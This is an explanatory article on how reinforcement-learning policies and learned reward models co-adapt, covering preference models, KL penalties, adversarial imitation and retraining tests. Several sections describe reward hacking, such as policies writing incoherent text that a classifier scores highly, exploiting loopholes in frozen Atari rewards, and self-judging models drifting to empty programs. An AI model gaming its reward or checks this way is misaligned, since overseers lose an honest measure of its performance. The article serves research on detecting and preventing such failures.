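# Co-adaptation between a policy and its learned reward model

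## The loop in which a policy and a reward model train each other

Co-adaptation between a policy and a reward model occurs when the two models train on each other's output and come to fit each other instead of the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods that train a model by trial and error. The *policy* is the model that acts, for example by moving the joints of a simulated robot, pressing buttons in a video game or writing an answer to a question. After it acts, it receives a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that earned a high reward more likely.

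In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A person can see whether the egg came out well, but it is hard to define "well" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Having someone score every action would cost too much, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements, and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The reward model had to extrapolate to the rest,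 and its accuracy there depended on which interactions people had seen.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

In that experiment contractors watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. (They could also declare a tie, or say that the two did not compare, in which case the pair dropped out.) The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. Let $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ be the reward that the reward model assigns to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

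$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

Only the gap between the two totals matters. If $\Delta$ is the first clip's total minus the second's, the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$: equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training then looks for the $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

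$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \Big( m \log p + (1 - m) \log (1 - p) \Big),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $m$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and one half after a tie. With language models the formula stays the same. A prompt $x$ and a whole answer $y$ take the place of the clip, and the reward model gives the pair a single score $r(x,y)$.

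The comparisons constrain the reward model only on the kinds of answers they cover. If every comparison is between two long answers, the reward model has no data on how to score short ones, but it will still score them, and the policy will still train on those scores.

### The KL penalty

Methods for language models therefore usually limit how far the policy may move. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start the policy $\pi$ as a copy of a pretrained language model $\rho$, the reference model, and train it on a modified reward:

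$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term lowers the reward for answers that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the term subtracts $2.3\beta$. The average log ratio over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reference model's. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes fixed $\beta$, which scales the penalty, and sometimes let a controller adjust it by at most 2% per update to hold the divergence at a chosen value.

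They use the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and to keep the policy near the range where the reward model is valid. In their writing-style tasks, people judged only the style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. The objective has kept the same form since, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) still give it as the standard one in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The penalty reduces how far the policy moves, but it does not make the reward model more accurate on the outputs the policy ends up producing.

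### The loop, step by step

A reward model that trains once, on a fixed set of comparisons, is an instance of *offline* reward training. In *online* reward training the comparisons keep coming while the policy learns. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, break the cycle into four phases:

1. The policy acts, at first more or less at random, and the system stores what it did.
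2. The system draws pairs of clips from the store, and an annotator (a person or a program) picks the better one of each pair.
3. The reward model refits to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. The policy trains on the refitted reward. Then the cycle starts again, with the behaviour that the policy now produces.

Implementations differ in whether the parts of the loop run at the same time or in turn. Christiano and colleagues ran them at the same time, with clips, comparisons and new reward parameters passing continuously between them. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran them in turn. On their full schedule, they collected 500 comparisons before the loop began and another 6,300 over 50 million steps of play, with fewer in each later round. In most of their runs, a program replaced the annotator and chose the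 clip with the higher true score, which let them check the learned reward against the true one.

After the first fit, Ziegler and colleagues refitted their reward model 19 more times over two million training episodes. Each time they started from the original language model with a new final layer, so no weights carried over from the previous reward model. The previous reward model still influenced the new one, because the policy trained on its rewards had written the samples that annotators were now comparing.

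### Adversarial imitation

The other common form of the loop needs no annotator, only recordings of an expert doing the task. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a *discriminator* $D$, a classifier that looks at a situation $s$ and an action $a$ and estimates whether they came from the policy (output near 1) or from the expert (output near 0). The policy trains to fool it. Both work on one expression and pull it in opposite directions:

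$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the behaviour of the policy or of the expert, and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a bonus for keeping its choices varied (Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in nearly all their experiments). The discriminator raises the expression by telling the two sources apart. The policy affects only the first and last terms, and it lowers the first by acting in ways that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The policy's reward is therefore $-\log D(s,a)$. Many papers label the classes the other way round. For example, *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) makes $D$ high on expert data and uses the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is the same reward with $D$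 and $1-D$ swapped.

In each round of the algorithm, the current policy produces some trajectories, the discriminator takes a gradient step towards separating them from the expert's, and the policy takes a step to increase the reward from the updated discriminator. It also has a KL limit, but the limit keeps each new policy close to the previous one, not to a fixed reference model, so it does not bound how far the discriminator's reward can move the policy over many steps.

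This works well for obtaining a policy. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, and on most of the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. But when training succeeds, the reward no longer distinguishes between actions. The discriminator can no longer tell the policy from the expert, so it outputs one half on everything either of them does, and the reward is about 0.69 throughout. In each round the discriminator trains on trajectories from the current policy and none from earlier ones, whereas the annotation buffer of Ibarz and colleagues keeps every comparison ever made.

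### Influence in both directions

In both forms of the loop, the policy determines which data the reward model sees, and this can determine whether training works. Ibarz and colleagues found that preference feedback alone led to no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two Atari games that demand long exploration. A policy that makes no progress produces similar clips, so an annotator can convey very little by comparing them. When the policy first learned from an expert's demonstrations, the clips became worth comparing and the method began to work.

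The reward model determines what behaviour the policy learns. It also changes while the policy is training, unlike the fixed reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms because these are more robust to a changing reward. For the robotics tasks, they also had to retune the exploration bonus, since a policy that has converged under the old reward may not explore enough to find behaviour that scores well under the new one.

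The two influences form a feedback loop, which creates a dilemma described by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model trained on fixed data is likely to misgeneralise, because the policy moves away from the behaviour that the data covered. Training the reward model jointly with the policy, on the policy's own samples, makes the system prone to "auto-induced distributional shift", in which the training data changes because of what the system itself has learned. Features that the reward model overrates spread through the data, while those it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and feedback has trouble correcting them once the policy no longer produces varied alternatives.

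Overrating a feature seems easier to correct than underrating one, because the policy learns to produce overrated features more often and underrated ones less often, which changes what annotators see. For example, a reward model might slightly overrate long answers and slightly underrate blunt ones, so that after some training the policy writes at length and is never blunt. Annotators now see plenty of long answers and can mark down the padded ones, as long as some pairs still differ in length. Ibarz and colleagues describe this kind of correction in their Atari runs, where annotators could label an exploit once it appeared often enough in the policy's play. But annotators no longer see blunt answers, so their comparisons can't show that some of them were good.

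The term "auto-induced distributional shift" comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which examines when a learning system has an incentive to change its own inputs, as a recommender system might by driving some users away. In the loop between policy and reward model, the shift happens even without such an incentive, because the policy's output is the reward model's input.

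With fixed data, the reward model would ideally be accurate on states the policy has never visited, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes. Machine learning models typically lack this accuracy because their predictions tend to be meaningful only on inputs like those they trained on. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) repeats the warning for current language models, where data from another policy creates a mismatch that can degrade performance. Casper and colleagues still class the whole dilemma as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it without abandoning learned rewards. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports that view for language models that repeat the loop several times. The severity of the problem there depends heavily on the designer's choices, such as whether to pool the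 preference data from all rounds and where to restart the policy.

### Three failures that look alike

People often describe any trouble in this loop as reward hacking. At least three different things can go wrong, and they leave different traces.

| Failure | Learned reward during training | True performance of the policy | A new policy that trains on the frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits a fixed reward | Rises | Stalls or falls | Likely to find similar exploits |
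| The reward fits only its own policy | High | Good | Does badly |
| Neither model learns | Flat, noisy or high for everything | Poor | Does badly |

*Reward hacking* in the strict sense means raising the learned reward without doing the intended task better, and it doesn't require joint training. In a test bed used by Ziegler and colleagues, a fixed classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive a text was. A policy that maximised this score without the KL penalty would end up writing incoherent text. The policy finds badly written text that the classifier scores highly, and the classifier does not change in response.

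A *policy-dependent reward* is harder to notice, because the policy that trained alongside it behaves well. McKinney and colleagues point out that this good behaviour does not show that the reward is good. The reward may have steered that one policy correctly along the path it happened to take, yet be wrong nearly everywhere else. The *retraining test* checks for this by freezing the reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring that policy by the true goal. A bad result matters to anyone who hopes to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different network. Someone who wants only the policy, for use in the environment where it trained, can keep it and throw the reward away. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but they argue that such a method has learned a policy and not a reward.

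Policy-dependence is understandably confused with reward hacking, because a new policy often fails on a policy-dependent reward by hacking it. This happened in some of the Atari games when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward. The original policy had not exploited those loopholes, or annotators had caught it doing so in time.

In the remaining case, the loop never gets started, or it settles on useless behaviour. A weak discriminator gives noisy rewards, the policy learns little from them, and its aimless behaviour gives the discriminator little to learn from. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested the effect of this noise by substituting a discriminator from a run that had already converged, and the policy learned better. (The paper calls this a "reward hacking" experiment, but not in the usual sense of the term.) Language models that grade their own work can fail in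 similar ways. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one model both to write programs and to judge them, describes a judge that gives every program a noncommittal 0.5 and a writer that drifts towards empty programs because they are easy to judge. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the corresponding danger is a verifier that approves everything, which makes the learned reward so high that someone watching only that number could mistake the run for a success.

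### Two uses of the word

Wang and colleagues use "co-adaptation" for a fault, in which the policy and evaluator converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. They also apply the term to developers, who repair an evaluator only for the policy to adapt to the repair. Other researchers use "co-adaptation" or "co-evolution" for something they want to achieve. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, update the two models alternately so that the reward model keeps up with the policy. *Cooper* (2025) tunes both within a single training step, and *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) trains one model both to act and to produce the guidance it acts on.

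These projects have a reasonable case, because a reward model that never updates becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and Ibarz and colleagues concluded from their Atari runs that joint training "is not intrinsically problematic". One paper reflects both the approving and the critical sense of co-adaptation. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) deliberately trains the same small set of added weights to write programs and to judge them, but it also names as a central risk that the training reward may rise while performance on unseen problems does not.

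## How a reward model comes to fit only its own policy

If a reward model is wrong about behaviour that its own policy never tries, the errors do no visible harm. They start to matter when a second policy trains on the same reward model, because the second policy begins with different behaviour and may explore in a different direction.

### Comparisons follow the policy

Annotators compare clips of the current policy's behaviour, so the mix of good and bad behaviour in the data depends on how quickly the policy improves between rounds of labelling. If the policy becomes good by the fifth of fifty rounds, annotators spend the other forty-five comparing good behaviour with slightly better behaviour, and the reward model can learn about bad behaviour only from the first five.

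Keeping the old comparisons only partly helps. Ibarz and colleagues sampled evenly from all their comparisons, but on the full schedule only about 7% came from before the loop began. In the runs with demonstrations, the policy had already learned from an expert when those early comparisons were collected, so they contained little aimless play.

The make-up of the data matters because a reward model cannot match the annotators' judgement everywhere. Training minimises the loss on the data at hand, and the best fit for one policy's behaviour is usually not the best for another's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point formally for language models. Reward model parameters learned from comparisons of the starting policy's answers are an inconsistent estimate of the parameters that suit the updated policy, which means the error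 remains however many of those answers people compare. Here the reward model fits an early policy and has to score a later one. When a new policy trains on an old reward, the same kind of mismatch arises because the reward model fits a later policy and has to score an early one.

### Forgetting in adversarial training

This problem is worse for a discriminator in adversarial imitation learning, because the basic method keeps no buffer. Luo and colleagues describe the discriminator's training as a series of separate tasks, one for each successive policy $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_N$. In round $i$, the discriminator learns to distinguish $\pi_i$ from the expert, and its data no longer includes the behaviour of earlier policies. Neural networks that learn tasks one after another tend to lose the earlier ones abruptly, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The weight changes that help to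 recognise $\pi_i$ can overwrite the weights that recognised earlier policies, and the loss in round $i$ does not penalise this.

Luo and colleagues call $\pi_i$ the "compatible policy" of the discriminator from round $i$. They argue that a discriminator gives roughly correct rewards only to policies that are not too far from its compatible policy. After successful training, the compatible policy behaves much like the expert, so a policy with random weights is very far from it. The discriminator's forgetting never harms the original policy, which has stopped behaving clumsily by the time the discriminator can no longer detect clumsy behaviour.

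Ho and Ermon's reward, $-\log D$, settles at about 0.69 for everything the expert does. If the final discriminator has forgotten some clumsy movement and outputs $D = 0.2$ for it, rating it as probably the expert's, the movement earns $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.6$, more than twice the reward for perfect imitation. Luo and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in HalfCheetah, a standard simulated task in which a two-legged robot learns to run, where the final discriminator scored poor behaviour above good.

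A common way to make a humanoid robot move naturally is to reward it for fooling a discriminator that compares its motion with a motion dataset. *FMP* (2026) points out the practical drawback that developers have to retrain the discriminator for every policy, using the whole dataset each time. *FMP* belongs to a newer group of methods that fit a generative model to the motion data in advance and then freeze it. Because that model never trains on any policy's behaviour, it can't come to fit one policy in particular.

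Preference-based reward models are less prone to forgetting as long as their training batches keep including early comparisons. They can still score behaviour incorrectly if it was never in the buffer.

### Scores with no data behind them

A reward model's score for behaviour outside its training data depends on how the network extrapolates, and partly on its random initial weights. Some of these scores are much too high, and McKinney and colleagues call them "reward delusions".

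Reward model errors can cause problems even if they average out to zero, because training pushes the policy toward the highest score. Suppose the errors in 1,000 unvisited situations are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be about 3.2 on average, and a policy that can reach all 1,000 situations will tend to end up in situations with errors near that size. The original policy has some protection against this as long as annotators continue to correct the errors it finds.

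The following example shows how little the comparisons may settle. A robot should run forward, and it has four possible behaviours: standing still, walking, running and rolling onto its back. Their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −1. Late in training the policy only walks and runs, so annotators compare only these two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a true difference of 1 means that they choose running 73% of the time. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons, 73 favour running and 27 favour walking. If $\Delta$ is the learned score of running minus that of walking, the loss is

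$$L(\Delta) = -73 \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - 27 \log \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, which gives $\Delta = \ln(73/27) \approx 0.99$. The reward model has recovered the true difference between walking and running almost exactly. But the scores of standing still and rolling over do not appear in the loss, so they can take any value. The three learned rewards in this table all have the same loss, 58.3. Only differences between scores matter, so walking is set to 1 in each.

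| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward A | Learned reward B | Learned reward C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Walking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rolling over | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The original policy chooses between walking and running, and it learns to run under all three rewards, so its behaviour doesn't show which reward it was trained on. A new policy with random weights may try all four behaviours. It learns to run under reward A but to roll over under reward B. Rolling over gets a learned reward of 3 under reward B, although its true reward is −1.

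Reward C causes a different problem. Running still has the highest score, as it should, but a robot probably has to learn to walk before it can run. If a policy that stands still takes a few steps, its score drops from 1.5 to 1, so training pushes it back to standing and it may never learn to run.

More comparisons between walking and running would not distinguish these rewards. Comparing standing still with rolling over would fix the difference between those two scores, but both could still rise or fall together relative to the rest. Preventing this requires some comparisons between bad and good behaviours. A real reward model is more constrained than this table suggests, because it uses the same weights for all behaviours, so what it learns about running affects its score for standing still. Without data, however, this effect is not guaranteed to be in the right direction.

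### How the retraining test works

The retraining test checks for such errors by training a new policy on the frozen reward to see whether it exploits them. The new policy starts from random weights and normally trains with the same algorithm and settings as the original, so that the experimenter can compare the true performance of the two. Because this comparison requires a measurable true goal, most of these experiments use games or simulated robots, with a program in place of the annotators. The program that McKinney and colleagues used samples its choices from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it makes mistakes at a realistic rate.

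A single new policy is weak evidence about a reward, since reinforcement learning often fails by bad luck. Separating a bad reward from a bad run takes several new policies per reward, and several rewards per method. It also helps to record the learned reward during the test. If it climbs while true performance falls, the new policy has found something like rolling over under reward B. If both stay low, the reward may resemble reward C, or the algorithm may have failed. A control run on the true reward can help distinguish the two.

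### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues ran the test on nine Atari games. For each game they took the reward model from the best run on the full labelling schedule, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. After 50 million steps, the new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward from its first step and the original had to learn from one that was poor at first and kept changing. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the learned reward rose dramatically while the score collapsed, because the new policies had found loopholes in the reward model.

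Ibarz and colleagues chose these three games because they are hard to explore. Points are also rare in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Many pairs of clips contain no points, so the program that replaces the annotator labels these pairs as ties, and the reward model learns little about what earns points.

They also point to errors in the timing of rewards. Their reward models generally agreed well with the game score over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps, the length of one clip. A comparison constrains only the total reward over a clip, so a reward model can get the total right while assigning reward at the wrong moment. For example, if it gives some reward just before the player picks up a key, a policy could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

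The experiment uses a new policy and also stops updating the reward, so it can't show whether the original policy would have found the same loopholes if it had kept training on the frozen reward. A baseline in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) suggests that freezing alone is often harmless. In that baseline, the reward model is frozen after a pretraining phase and the same policy keeps training on it. Over ten seeds per task, the baseline matched an oracle on the true objective in five of seven tasks, including HalfCheetah.

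In the robot-control tasks, the reward model was frozen when the policy switched from random exploration to acting on what it had learned. The reward model had therefore trained only on random behaviour. It still worked, which fits the idea that a reward model needs broad data more than data from good policies. But this is only indirect support, because no new policy was trained from scratch on these rewards.

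### More training for the policy, a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues looked for what makes a reward fail the test. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, where the true reward is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for large movements, so a failure there is hard to blame on a complicated goal. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds, but the runs differed in how long the policy trained between rounds. It trained for 20,000 steps per round when the total budget was one million steps, and for 160,000 when the budget was eight million.

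For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and then trained five new policies on each of the ten learned rewards. With a larger budget, the original policies performed better but the new ones performed worse. Someone who judged the method by the original policy, as most earlier work did, would have chosen the budget that produced the worst rewards for training new policies.

The distribution of the comparisons may explain this. In an example run with eight million steps, the clips were concentrated at high true reward, while in a run with one million they covered the whole range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to the high-reward region because it has few comparisons from the transition between low and high reward. It then gives poor guidance to a policy that starts at random, much as reward C does. This is plausible, but they present it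 as a hypothesis and did not test it by rebalancing the comparisons at a fixed budget. The 50 new policies per budget also share ten rewards, so the effective sample is smaller than 50.

McKinney and colleagues did not find the same effect in a simpler task, a 10 × 10 grid in which the policy starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching another. A longer budget first improved both the original and new policies, then made little difference, and the new policies did slightly better than the originals. The learned reward drifted away from the true one after about 400,000 steps, according to a distance measure that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy, but this drift didn't hurt the new policies. McKinney and colleagues suspect that performance doesn't decline gradually in small grids because either the original policy finds the best behaviour for the learned reward in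 every round, and the new one does equally well, or the original explores too little and reward learning fails altogether.

The evidence that a larger budget does harm therefore comes from one simulated robot, and it does not show that training the policy less always gives a better reward.

### What an ensemble changed

Another grid task shows the spurious high scores directly. A wall with a narrow gap divides its 20 × 20 cells into an inside half and an outside half. The true reward favours staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the reward model saw few clips from the outside.

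The reward model receives each cell as a separate input, with no information about which cells are neighbours. If a cell never appears in the data, the comparisons don't train its input weights, so its score depends heavily on their initial values. McKinney and colleagues also made the test stricter than usual in the grids by computing the new policy directly as a near-optimal solution for the learned reward, without trial and error. This meant the policy couldn't miss a spuriously high score through lack of exploration.

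With a single reward model, some new policies across the 20 seeds did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. McKinney and colleagues then trained an ensemble of five reward models, each on a different resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised scores. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

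Averaging helps because the five models tend to make different errors about the outside cells. If the errors in the earlier calculation were independent across five models, averaging would cut their standard deviation from 1 to about 0.45, and the largest of 1,000 errors from about 3.2 to about 1.4. In the grid, averaging brought most spurious scores below those of cells the comparisons covered.

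The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies, so a comparison based on them alone would have shown no reason to use it. It also added no information about the outside, where the reward was still a guess, though a less extreme one. McKinney and colleagues report the ensemble result for this grid but not for HalfCheetah, and they warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

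### Rewards that pass the test

Some learned rewards do train new policies successfully. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward that a policy would exploit, then learn a correction to it from comparisons between the current policy and a fixed reference policy. New policies trained on the corrected rewards with different seeds performed close to optimally in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring.

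In glucose monitoring, the new policy's performance deteriorated when it trained for many more steps than the policies had during reward learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps. The original policy might also have got worse with more training, so this failure may have little to do with the policy being new.

The handwritten reward probably explains part of the success, because it supplies a reasonable score where there are no comparisons. The choice of pairs may explain another part, since each pair compares the current policy's behaviour with something quite different. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew both clips from the current policy in half of the pairs, learning became less stable and generally needed more comparisons. A reference policy that acted at random worked about as well as a sensible one, which suggests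 that the reference policy helped because of the range of behaviour it showed.

### Two readings of a failed retraining

Ibarz et al. and McKinney et al. draw different conclusions from similar results. Ibarz et al. ask whether training the policy and reward model together harms the policy. Policies trained on a finished reward model did not outperform jointly trained ones in any of the nine games. If a changing reward were a serious handicap, the finished model should have given better results in at least some of them. Ibarz et al. found persistent reward hacking only when feedback had stopped. They conclude that joint training is not harmful in itself, and they advise having a person keep giving feedback during training.

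McKinney and colleagues ask whether the method has learned a reward at all. When a new policy fails to learn the task from the reward model, they credit the model only with "a helpful inductive bias during training". On this view, the reward model helped steer the original policy at each stage but never fully described the task.

A single run can produce an excellent policy and a useless reward model. If a new policy trained on that reward model performs badly, this undermines any claim that the system has learned what people want. The failure matters much less if annotators will keep correcting the reward model for as long as any policy trains on it.

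Both positions have weaknesses. The Atari result supports joint training as a way to get a policy, but in the three hardest games the reward's quality depended partly on continued feedback from annotators. Against the other position, training a new policy from random weights is a demanding test, because the reward must correctly score behaviour that no competent policy would show. In the other six Atari games the frozen rewards did not suffer the same collapse, so joint training does not always spoil the reward. And if every future policy starts as a copy of a competent one, the reward's errors about untrained policies' behaviour may never matter.

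### Retraining results for language models

Language models are usually in this last situation. A new policy starts from a model that already writes fluent text, often the same supervised model the original policy started from. The reward model's first comparisons typically came from that model's answers, and a KL penalty discourages the new policy from moving far from its starting point. The retraining test is therefore easier to pass with a language model than with a robot that begins with random movements.

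*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* comes close to such a test. In one variant, each of four rounds trains a reward model only on answers from the previous round's policy, then restarts the policy from the supervised model and trains it on this reward. The restarted policies did better than the first-round policy, whose reward model had learned from the supervised model's own answers. They should have done badly if the rewards fitted only the policies that had supplied their data. On a much larger reward model, used in place of human judgement, the first-round policy's score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, while the scores of fourth-round policies stayed positive.

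Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked even better. Most of that gain seems to come from having more data, because a sample from all rounds, limited to the size of one round, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. The models were small (410 million parameters for the policy and 70 million for the main reward models), and the latest-data variant was run with four seeds, while the others had eight.

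In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tested rewards they had reconstructed from finished policies. They first trained small language models to write less toxic text. They then fitted a new reward to score those models' answers above toxic answers from the untuned models, and used it to train the supervised starting model again. For a 70-million-parameter model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts was 12.4% at the start, 6.7% after the original training and 6.2% after training on the reconstructed reward. For a 410-million-parameter model, the original training reduced toxicity only slightly, and training on the reconstructed reward had about the same effect (23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%).

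These pairs compare the starting model's answers with the finished policy's, so they cover the kinds of answers a new policy should give at both the start and the end of training. The result also depended on which policy the reward was reconstructed from. Rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues reconstructed from badly trained policies raised the smaller model's toxicity to 16.5%, above its starting level.

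*RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, and measured the outcome on nine tasks. Nearly all the reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts worked, even though their accuracy on the benchmark varied widely. When the reward model came from a different base model, performance dropped sharply, and some of the most accurate reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

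None of these reward models had trained jointly with the policy, so co-adaptation cannot be the cause. But the result shows that a reward model can be accurate in general and still work poorly for training a particular policy. The same reward models did well at the less demanding task of picking the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy predicted the results of this selection well, with a correlation of 0.87. Unlike training, selection does not change the policy. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to use a good reward model's recipe to train their own version within their setup, instead of reusing the finished model.

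## When neither the policy nor the reward model learns anything useful

Some runs produce neither a good policy nor a usable reward, whereas a policy-dependent reward at least comes with a policy that does its task well. Some of these failed runs stall early. In others, mostly with language models that score their own answers, the reward reaches its maximum while the answers become nonsense.

### Noise that holds both models back

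*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* studies the stall in tasks where the reward comes from a classifier, called the discriminator, that trains alongside the policy. In one task, the policy views a cluttered 60 × 60 pixel image of a handwritten digit through a 4 × 4 pixel window. The policy moves the window up to 18 times, and then the discriminator estimates which digit the image contains. The policy's reward rises with the probability given to the correct digit. At first the policy moves the window at random and sees mostly background, so the discriminator can do little better than guess, and its rewards don't show the policy which movements helped.

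Let $y$ be the right label, $\tau$ everything the policy saw, and $q(y \mid \tau)$ the probability that the discriminator gives the right label. Earlier methods commonly used the reward

$$r_{\log} = \log q(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the chance of guessing the label without looking, which is one in ten for digits. An ideal discriminator would output $p(y \mid \tau)$, the probability that the evidence really supports. The noise in the reward is the difference between the two logarithms:

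$$\varepsilon_{\log} = \log q(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y \mid \tau).$$

The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. Suppose the discriminator's estimate is off by 0.01, equally often too low and too high:

| Ideal probability | Reward error if 0.01 too low | Reward error if 0.01 too high | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.013 | +0.012 | −0.0001 |
| 0.02 | −0.69 | +0.41 | −0.14 |

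If the discriminator's error $\delta$ averages zero, the average error in the reward is roughly $-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] / 2p(y \mid \tau)^2$. When a policy has collected little evidence, $p(y \mid \tau)$ is low. Policies early in training therefore get the noisiest rewards, which are also too low on average.

The paper proposes dropping the logarithm and cutting off negative values:

$$r = \max\big(q(y \mid \tau) - p(y),\ 0\big).$$

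An error of 0.01 in the probability now changes the reward by at most 0.01. Because the image does contain the right digit, an ideal discriminator would rarely rate that digit below chance. An estimate below chance is therefore probably a mistake, and the cut-off gives the policy zero for it instead of a penalty. This *clipped linear reward* also stays between 0 and $1 - p(y)$, whereas the original logarithmic reward has no lower limit.

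The paper tested three rewards with a discriminator from a finished run: the logarithmic one, the clipped linear one, and a simple 1 or 0 for a right or wrong guess. All three worked about equally well. When the discriminator was still learning, only the clipped linear reward came close to that level. The linear reward therefore does better because it passes on less of the discriminator's noise.

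The gain was largest in a task with 128 labels. The policy receives one label at random and has 20 steps to walk through four connected rooms. The discriminator then tries to recover the label from where the policy ended up, so the policy has to learn a different destination for each label. With the clipped linear reward, the policy learned to reach all the rooms and did almost as well as a more complicated method that uses an ensemble of discriminators, while with the clipped logarithmic reward it mainly explored the first room. Clipping alone increased the number of destinations the policy learned by about 23 with the linear reward, but by only about 1.5 with the logarithmic one.

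In a third task, a robot walks around a table to count objects, some of them hidden behind others. The clipped linear reward again gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy. In an example from the run with the right-or-wrong reward, the robot guessed the number without moving.

Reducing noise is not enough by itself. The paper also reports results for a reward based on the sixth power of the probability, which has little noise because it maps probabilities below 0.5 to nearly zero. This reward did worse than the linear one because it also removed most of the difference between useless and fairly useful evidence.

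These results come from three random seeds per setting. The analysis also assumes that the discriminator's errors are symmetric and average zero. This was approximately true in the digit task, except at the very start of training, when a stall is most likely. The method makes rewards less noisy but does not directly address uninformative data from the policy. The paper reports no tests on language models or on rewards based on human preferences.

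### Rewards that vanish before the policy can earn them

A learned reward can also shrink to zero before its policy has found anything. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) splits a task's known reward into several learned rewards, each with its own policy. A policy pursuing one reward should collect little of the others. In the simplest example, a 5 × 5 grid has a reward in each corner, and each of four learned rewards should cover a different corner.

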